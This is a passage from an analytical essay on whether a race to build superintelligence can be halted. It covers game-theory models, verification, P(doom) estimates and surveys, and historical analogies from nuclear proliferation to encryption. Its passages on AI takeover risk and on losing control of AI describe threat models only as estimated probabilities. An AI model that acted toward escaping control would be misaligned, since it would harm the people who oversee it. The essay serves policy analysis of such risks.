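A large lead creates a different problem. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader should pause even if the laggard doesn't. The laggard should race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". Convincing the leading country of the danger might therefore not be enough, and the country behind may need more persuading.

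In both models, somebody still builds the technology when both sides hold back. The careful path in Abraham and colleagues leads to AGI, and the pause in Roussel and colleagues leads to a safe winner. The models therefore represent pacing better than an open-ended halt.

### A race already under way

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. Tan compares the payoff of a state that deploys AGI first with that of the state that comes second. If the AGI is misaligned, both states suffer the same disaster, so the loss cancels out of the comparison. The size of the loss therefore gives neither state a reason to let the other go first. The same happens in the worked example, where the advantage of racing against a rival that races is 50 − 50*d*, which does not include the 200 lost in a disaster.

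Fear of disaster can speed up the race if each side thinks its own safety work is better. For example, a state might give its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. If disaster has a payoff of -200, the ten-point difference adds 20 to the value of going first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has presented his company as a safer alternative to a rival.

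This is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough danger will stop a race by itself, but weaker evidence that a race cannot stop. The comparison assumes that one side will deploy, so it omits what both would get if neither did. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating. The results are compatible because a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race.

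Tan also thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work by changing what each side expects the other to do. Tan would rather change the payoffs by sharing the gains and by making developers post large deposits, which they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. If the winner and loser split the gains equally, neither has a reason to deploy first.

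### What verification changes

Verification lets parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and how much it helps depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even when it knows the other is honest, so detection helps only if punishment follows. In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold as long as the other does, so verification may be enough without punishment. In the worked example with a *d* of 0.2, a state that is 50% sure its rival will hold should race, but if inspections make it 70% sure, it should hold. Amodei's objection that nobody can enforce a stop is therefore strongest if authoritarian governments would want to cheat on an agreement that everyone else was keeping.

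Katzke and Futerman point out that verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it can put a state's security at risk. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less compute.

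Knowing how close a rival is to success can also be dangerous. In Tan's analysis, monitoring calms a race early on, when it shows that neither side is near the goal. Near the end, however, a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy has a reason to rush out an unsafe system first. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about skill can be dangerous in a similar way. The safest inspections would show whether a state is building a forbidden system while revealing as little as possible about how well it could build one. That may be difficult because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The chips it runs on may be easier to count.

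### Whether the conditions hold

These models can show that rivalry does not always rule out a halt, because a halt is stable under certain conditions. Whether those conditions hold has to be established separately, since the modellers choose the size of the prize and the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for disaster, so a state that pauses alone can only lose, and the prisoner's dilemma follows from the set-up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risk.

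In practice, a halt depends on how leaders judge the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that governments take the risk more seriously than they once did, but not that they fear it more than losing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is entirely about the prize. Governments are also made up of people with different interests, and a president facing an election may give less weight to a disaster that would come after it.

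Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Amodei was too quick to assume that authoritarian countries would keep going, and an American sprint to win the race could provoke China into joining it. His essay criticises people who predict catastrophe from tidy theories about how AI will behave, but his own prediction about authoritarian governments was also an untested theory. When he published it, no one had offered China a halt that both sides could verify.

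## A high probability of doom compared with doom that is already fixed

In the game models, the chance of disaster depends on whether anyone races. People who discuss the danger in public usually give a single figure, P(doom), which is their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That figure already includes their guess about whether anyone will hold back. Someone might give a very high figure because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or because they think people could prevent it but won't.

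### An average and a minimum

P(doom) is the average risk of catastrophe across the courses people could take, with each risk weighted by the chance that people take that course. The claim that doom is already locked in is true only if catastrophe is certain even under the safest course still open.

Suppose the risk is 90% on the present course and 40% under a treaty, and there is a 20% chance that governments adopt the treaty. P(doom) is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Yet the treaty would cut the risk by 50 points, so each percentage point added to its chance of adoption lowers p(doom) by half a point. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption by a tenth of a point would lower p(doom) by 0.05 points. If doom means extinction, that would save about four million lives on average, out of eight billion.

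Now suppose the risk is 15% whatever anyone does. P(doom) is much lower in this case, and humanity will probably survive, but neither a treaty nor more safety research would improve its chances.

Someone with a p(doom) of 80% can also seriously doubt that doom is locked in. In the treaty example, the chance that doom is locked in can't be more than 40%, because locked-in doom would happen even with the treaty.

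A high p(doom) limits how optimistic someone can be about politics. If someone puts p(doom) at 95% and thinks a worldwide halt would be completely safe, they can give such a halt at most a 5% chance, because a higher chance would bring their p(doom) below 95%.

### What goes into the published figures

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of doom. The lowest is less than 0.01%, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the highest is 99.9%, from Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is at 20% and Amodei is at 10% to 25%. The list gives 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% for him. Some people count only extinction as doom, while others include a permanent loss of human power. The estimates also depend on what each person expects institutions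 to do, which the numbers alone don't show. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build the number from parts. They think humanity survives if any one of four things happens:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
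- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave people alone
- people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones

P(doom) is the chance that all four safeguards fail. It is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If each safeguard has a 10% chance of working, p(doom) is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, p(doom) is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. Moderate disagreements about each safeguard can therefore lead to very large disagreements about p(doom).

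Of the imaginary forecasters described by Cappelen and colleagues, the one most confident in a ban gives it a 30% chance and has a p(doom) of 48%. With the same numbers but no chance of a ban, p(doom) would be 68%. If a ban were certain, it would be zero, because Cappelen and colleagues mean a ban that holds for thousands of years. The 48% figure alone doesn't show how much the risk depends on one political decision.

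A few people publish separate estimates for different courses of action. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. The 68-point gap may overstate the effect of cooperation itself, because governments capable of that much cooperation would probably handle AI better in other ways too.

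Kokotajlo gave figures of the same kind in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions. He and his co-authors give their proposed slowdown, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even then. If "more likely than not" means 60% and the slowdown has a 10% chance, the weighted average risk is 55.5%. This is rough because losing control and total catastrophe are not quite the same outcome. But his 15% estimate limits the probability he can give to doom being locked in, since a locked-in catastrophe would happen under his plan as well.

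### What surveys have found

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is the newest study to use a standard survey question about how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers this question. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about p(doom), so their answers are weak evidence about the risk itself.

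Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, describes a University College London survey in which researchers answered in their own words and 3% named existential risk. But a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still name a more immediate worry, so this result is weak evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is.

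In March 2026, Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about the danger of AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience and matched 89 people's answers from before and after the talk. The median estimate of the risk rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%. Most of these people were not AI experts, and all had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. The question was unusual because respondents had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Kestin and Soares did not ask about the risk if governments did intervene, so their results don't show how much of the risk the audience thought people could prevent. But 96% agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which suggests they thought something could be done.

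In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, and didn't specify any policy. People who work on preventing catastrophe are also more likely than most people to expect one.

AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The question that Kestin and Soares later adapted was answered by 1,321 of them, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the question had four versions, and the median was about 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of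 the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He objected that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that different wordings produced similar answers. That partly answers the objection, but all the wordings mentioned extinction, so they could all have influenced respondents in the same way.

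None of these surveys asked the same people to estimate both the risk on the present course and the risk under a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that one 2023 question had respondents suppose that someone had developed AI able to outperform humans at every task, but that condition was about technology, not a halt.

Doom can't be more likely to be locked in than to happen. So if the median p(doom) in the 2023 results is 5%, the answers from at least half of the researchers who responded imply at most a 5% chance that catastrophe is already unavoidable.

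### Amodei's dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed quantity. He recalls that when he was deciding whether to work on AI, some people imagined building it as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thought then, and still thinks, that the odds depend on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks very small.

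He is right that a figure such as his own 10% to 25% doesn't describe a property of the technology. But people may be able to change a risk without being able to make it small. In the treaty example, they can cut the risk by more than half and still face a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Amodei also rules out a pause, which he still considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He would rather slow development enough to handle it safely. He therefore rejects locked-in doom but accepts part of the unstoppable-race claim. Someone who agreed that a pause is infeasible, but thought no developer, however careful, could build superintelligence safely, would come close to believing in locked-in doom.

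### Russell's threshold

Russell's threshold compares the time left before people lose control of AI with the time needed to work out how to control it. The first depends on how fast capabilities grow, and the second on how much effort researchers make. According to Gardels, Russell says people at the AI companies admit they are "not really even working on" the control problem. That is an exaggeration, since the largest companies employ alignment researchers. But if there is any truth in it, a solution is far off partly because few people are looking for one.

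Suppose that at the current pace, people will lose control of AI in four years, but researchers will need eight to find a solution. The world has then passed Russell's threshold. If governments cut the pace of AI development to a third, those four years of progress will take twelve. Researchers working at the same speed as before will still finish in eight, four years before people would lose control.

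In this example, governments that act immediately have to halve the pace to break even. If they wait, both amounts of remaining work shrink by the same number of years, so they have to slow the pace even more.

| Years before the slowdown starts | Years of AI progress left, at the old pace | Years of safety work left | Slowdown needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 times slower |
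| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 times slower |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 times slower |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 times slower |

If governments could slow development at most fivefold, the point of no return would come at the end of year three, a year before people lost control but at least three years after the world passed Russell's threshold. If governments could stop development completely, the point of no return would come only when people lost control.

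This calculation assumes that safety research continues at full speed while capabilities slow down. That assumption is less realistic the more safety researchers need advanced AI for their work, and Kokotajlo thinks they probably do need it. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers working alone. But he thinks a few years might be enough with the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as able as a human and thinking a hundred times as fast. He therefore wants governments to pause AI at roughly human level, where he thinks people could still control it, and use it for safety research.

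When he gave that interview, his median forecast was that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. By his own estimates, the world has passed Russell's threshold, yet he gave the interview to promote a plan for avoiding the catastrophe. Russell says the crossing is hard to notice, and nobody knows how long either process will take.

### High estimates and calls for action

Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time. Yet *AI 2040*, published by his group, the AI Futures Project, describes its plan as "plausible enough to aim for".

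Yampolskiy's 99.9% is harder to interpret. If it covers every course people might take, humanity has a one in a thousand chance of surviving by any route, including his proposed turn to narrow AI. If he means the risk once someone builds superintelligence, the figure doesn't measure how likely people are to make that turn. His advice makes sense under either reading, but is much more hopeful under the second.

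The same distinction matters for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and whose p(doom) is above 95% according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The book he published with Soares in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "Shut It Down". Its title is about as strong a claim as possible about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, but it doesn't cover what happens if nobody does.

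### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky sounded much closer to declaring doom certain on 1 April 2022, in a post usually called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, and he called survival unattainable. He did not expect a halt to help either, writing that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The April Fools' date led some readers to wonder whether he was joking. According to a later comment he endorsed, only the title and the post's last question and answer were jokes.

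But the post also proposes a measure of progress that would make no sense if doom were certain. Yudkowsky suggested that people aim for "dignity", measured by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and doubling them adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second increase is more than 150 times as large in percentage points. If the chance were exactly zero, doubling the odds would leave them at zero and no project could add dignity, so Yudkowsky was rounding when he wrote of doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%".

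When an imaginary reader asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up the fight, Yudkowsky replied, "Don't be ridiculous." He said people might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier, and he wanted them to be ready to take advantage of it. He warned them not to count on this, because he expected most surprises to make things harder.

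Log odds rise whenever the probability of survival rises, so maximising one leads to the same actions as maximising the other. Using log odds only changes how large an achievement looks, which matters mostly for morale. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the bleak odds as given but objects that talk of dying is demotivating. It prefers a phrase from card games, in which an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* disputes the odds themselves, and argues that there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if people put in very little effort.

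In *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors held back together, this "just delays this time limit", because weaker actors would later become able to build AGI. His organisation, MIRI, has since come to see much more value in delay. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful about persuading governments to hold AI back. The 2025 book makes both claims.

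Few people, if any, publicly hold that doom is already fixed. Even Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo do not. Some people may believe it without saying so, since someone convinced that nothing could help would have little reason to publish or campaign.

To be sure that doom is locked in, a person has to be sure both that nobody can make superintelligence safe in time and that nobody can stop others from building it. Someone who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 90% sure of both. Yudkowsky came close to claiming both in 2022. In 2025 he still claimed that nobody could make superintelligence safe in time, but he was asking governments to stop anyone from building it.

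## How past forecasts of unstoppable technologies fared

People have predicted before that nobody could stop a dangerous technology from spreading, and some gave dates that have now passed. The best-documented forecasts are about nuclear weapons, because US government analysts spent decades forecasting their spread and the government has since declassified many of those forecasts.

### The certainty of nuclear war

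In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow said that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. The *New York Times* put this on its front page. Schelling (2005) recalled in his economics Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to find it extravagant. The nuclear powers enlarged their arsenals during the 1960s, but no thermonuclear war occurred.

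Snow gave his reasons in an address to scientists, extracts of which appeared in *State Department in Statement to FAS Eases Restrictions on Government Scientists*, an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter. He said that a dozen or more states could acquire nuclear bombs in perhaps six years. He called it a statistical truth that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. By the end of 1966, only five countries had tested a bomb.

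Snow was right that any constant yearly risk of nuclear war makes one almost certain eventually, but that doesn't give a date. A 99% chance of war within ten years requires a yearly risk of about 37%. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without a nuclear war is less than one in a trillion. At 1% a year, it is about 52%. The record therefore refutes Snow's forecast, but it doesn't show whether the world was safe or moderately lucky. Schelling hesitated over whether to call the outcome a stunning achievement or stunning good fortune.

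Schelling gave much of the credit to a taboo against using nuclear weapons, which powerful people had tried to break. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told colleagues that "somehow or other" they had to remove it. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. By 1964, after 19 years in which no country had used them, President Johnson was describing any use as a political decision of the highest order. Each year without nuclear war made the next use harder to justify. As far as Schelling knew, nobody even discussed using nuclear weapons during the Soviet Union's long and humiliating war in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

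The taboo on using nuclear weapons is a good example of restraint growing stronger over time, but it did not stop governments from building them. It also formed after the world had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas a taboo on building superintelligence would have to form without a comparable disaster.

### How many countries would get the bomb

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy about the stalled talks on banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four, and that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb.

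People who quote this forecast often leave out the words "unless we are successful". Less than five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Kennedy gave the warning to win support for a treaty, and he got part of what he wanted, so his forecast did not simply fail. But the test ban can't explain the whole difference between the forecast and the outcome, because a country can build a simple bomb without testing it in the atmosphere.

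*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of such forecasts for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. It found that they were far more pessimistic than events justified, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. These are some of the forecasts it collected, along with what happened.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
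|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could each produce a bomb within ten years | France did |
| National Planning Association, a US research group, 1960 | 12 countries could each produce a few bombs within five years | France and China built bombs |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within ten years | China and Israel did |
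| Leonard Beaton, a British scholar, 1966 | There could be 32 nuclear states by 1995 | There were eight |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build nuclear explosives | Pakistan and South Africa built them |

Most of these forecasts are about what countries could do, which makes them hard to refute. Sweden, for example, could have built a bomb. The mistake was to assume that every country that could build one would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Canada was arguably already an exception. Two years later Beaton and his co-author John Maddox, who were more optimistic than most, judged that Canada had been capable since 1957 and was hostile to having a bomb of its own.

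McNamara's memorandum shows that judging countries by how much they wanted the bomb would have been a better method. He named eight countries (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel) and rated each one's desire for it. Only China and Israel got a rating above "moderate", and they were the two that built the bomb within his ten years. India tested a device in 1974, a year after that period ended. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The method wasn't perfect, because McNamara rated Egypt's desire as highly as Israel's and Egypt never built a bomb.

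US intelligence forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well when it considered countries' motives. An estimate of 21 October 1964, five days after China's first test, concluded that there would be no "widespread proliferation" in the next ten years, according to the Wilson Center's *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (1964). The analysts gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb. They thought Japan and West Germany were unlikely to build one, in Japan's case partly because of opposition at home. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* criticizes the judgment that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build a bomb. That mistake looks smaller in a less redacted copy, which shows that the analysts also expected Israel to try to produce a weapon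 within several years unless outside pressure deterred it.

Analysts expected too many countries to want the bomb, but they often underestimated how soon the determined ones would get it. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, US intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. In 1960 it correctly expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964, but two years later it decided that the test might come several years after 1963. The leading AI companies are more like these determined countries than like the ones that never wanted the bomb.

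Wrong forecasts about a rival can also drive an arms race. In 1957 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. Yusuf thinks such projections helped justify a much larger American arsenal than deterrence required, although they also strengthened the case for arms control. Lovely notes in The Guardian that the United States built the first atomic bomb partly because it wrongly believed Germany was ahead. Such errors can be enough to prevent a halt in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop.

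Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, blames the pessimism on a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that American experts and policymakers shared and that narrowed what they thought possible. People who share such a view discuss how fast to carry out existing policies and seldom consider new ones. Time's mid-1960s essay *Nuclear Proliferation* described smaller nations as under "increasing and perhaps irresistible pressure" to join the arms race. Many people who write about AI today assume something similar.

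### Why the bomb spread slowly

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Lovely counts roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes in all, and governments abandoned most of them.

Lack of knowledge did not keep the other countries from building nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Livermore Laboratory in California asked a few physicists to design a bomb using only published sources. Within three years they had a credible design, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*. A country with a design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 device, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on stricter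 rules for what they would sell.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, made it easier to check what others were doing. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors track their nuclear material. The treaty didn't stop everyone. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced it was leaving.

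Alliances probably mattered as much as the treaty. In 1960 the CIA thought that Italy, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands would be able to build bombs but weren't interested. Yusuf attributes their lack of interest to trust in American protection. The superpowers also used threats, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programmes. But outsiders could also speed up the spread of the bomb, as the Soviet Union did when it helped China in the 1950s.

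Some states gave up nuclear weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its arsenal around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, sent them to Russia.

This history is strong evidence that not every country able to build a powerful weapon will do so, but much weaker evidence that none will. The United States and the Soviet Union raced each other for four decades, and many of the countries that refrained relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, limiting the number of developers to nine, as with nuclear-armed states today, would not prevent it, and no country would be safer for having an ally that built it.

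### Genes, clones and edited embryos

Biologists have stopped their own work at least once. In July 1974, American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying dangerous genes might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which the US government turned into guidelines the next year. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

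This was a short pause, lasting less than a year for most experiments, and rapid development followed, though Lovely uses it as an example of people restraining a valuable technology. Pausing was also unusually easy because relatively few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and nobody had a product to sell yet. The pause does show that researchers in a competitive field can stop together while they work out rules, contrary to some versions of the unstoppable-race claim.

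Forecasts about human cloning have done worse than forecasts about the bomb. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote in 1971 that if research continued undirected, a cloned human would most likely be born within 20 to 50 years. No such birth had been confirmed when the 50 years ended in 2021. Predictions got bolder after Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. In 2001 two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, announced plans to clone a baby within about two years. In December 2002 the company Clonaid said it had done so, but it never produced evidence.

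According to Lovely, human cloning has been technically possible for over a decade, and nobody has been born that way. Many countries ban it, but few people want it anyway, since couples who can't conceive have other treatments, and attempts in animals often end in miscarriage or early death. So cloning shows that a forecast based on feasibility alone can fail badly, but we can learn little from it about technologies in great demand.

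Editing the genes of embryos, so that children inherit the changes, is a harder test. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, told the journal *Nature* that he might implant edited embryos by the end of that year if he got approval, but no birth followed.

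Restraint on embryo editing is now under more pressure. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, set out to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million, and Altman was among its backers. Both companies described their plans as research that would have to establish safety first. American law still bars the drug regulator from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and in May 2025 several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium. One prison sentence helped maintain the restraint for several years, but investors are now funding the technique and expect demand to grow as it gets safer.

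### Where the forecasts of spread were right

In 1988 Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, wrote a manifesto about encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. He correctly predicted that governments would try to slow or halt its spread and would fail. As Barnett and colleagues recount, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let the authorities read the messages it protected. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. His supporters got around the export rules by printing the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

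May correctly predicted that encryption would spread, but he was wrong about much of what would follow. For example, he predicted that it would transform governments' ability to tax and to control economic life, which hasn't happened so far.

Britain tried to keep its lead in the Industrial Revolution by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of the workers who understood it. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789 having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. Others smuggled out machines or drawings. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and ended the ban on machinery in 1843, long after the United States, France and Belgium had industries of their own.

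Barnett and his co-authors also use the example of the printing press. Catholic rulers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. A printer expelled from one city could set up in the next, and smugglers could carry books across borders. But Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing in Arabic script until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether this was because the sultans banned printing or because too few readers wanted printed books.

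In all three cases, one person could carry everything that mattered across a border. The same is true of an AI model once its developer has published it, since anyone can copy the files, but it is much less true of what is needed to train a new frontier model.

### Comparing the conditions

The table compares these cases on the conditions that seem most likely to decide whether restraint holds. The entries are rough judgements.

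| Technology | Payoff to those who go ahead | Substitutes | Visibility of the work | Scarce inputs | Number of actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, military | An ally's weapons | Fairly high | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Dozens of states | Nine states have them |
| Recombinant DNA | Small at first, large later | Few | Low | Trained biologists | Relatively few laboratories | Short pause, then regulation |
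| Human cloning and embryo editing | Small so far | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Low | Human eggs, skilled staff | Many clinics and laboratories | No confirmed clones, three edited children |
| Strong encryption | Large | None | Very low | None | Anyone with a computer | Worldwide spread |
| Textile machinery | Large, commercial | Hand labour, at a much higher cost | Low | Skilled mechanics | Thousands of workers and merchants | Spread within decades |
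| Printing | Large | Copying by hand, at a much higher cost | Moderate | Type and skilled printers | Many towns and rulers | Fast spread in Europe, slow elsewhere |
| Frontier AI | Very large, commercial and military | Narrow AI, for some purposes | High for data centres, low for algorithms | Advanced chips | A few companies at present | Undecided |

Restraint failed where a technology promised large benefits, many people could go ahead with it, and governments had no scarce input to control. It held where few people wanted the technology, as with cloning, or where states could monitor and control something every builder needed, as with nuclear weapons. AI resembles encryption and textile machinery in its large potential benefits, but it is closer to nuclear weapons in that it depends on a scarce input and has few developers at the frontier. The nuclear comparison fits best overall, although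 nuclear restraint worked on latecomers and hardly at all on the leading countries.

AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons in at least two ways. AI companies have more than a billion users and can spend their revenue on lobbying as well as research, whereas nuclear weapons never earned their makers much from ordinary customers. A data centre training a forbidden model may also look much like one serving chatbots, while an enrichment plant that makes bomb-grade uranium is hard to pass off as civilian.

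Fear of losing control could make AI easier to restrain, since governments that built bombs expected to keep control of them.

Even when a treaty exists, it matters whether other countries can detect violations. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in the world. Counting signatures would have missed this failure. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, which Lovely cites as an example of rivals cooperating, phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air.

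AI Impacts, which ran the large survey of AI researchers, has looked for technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives to pursue them. In a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, its founder, Katja Grace, listed candidates including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about half a million people a year.

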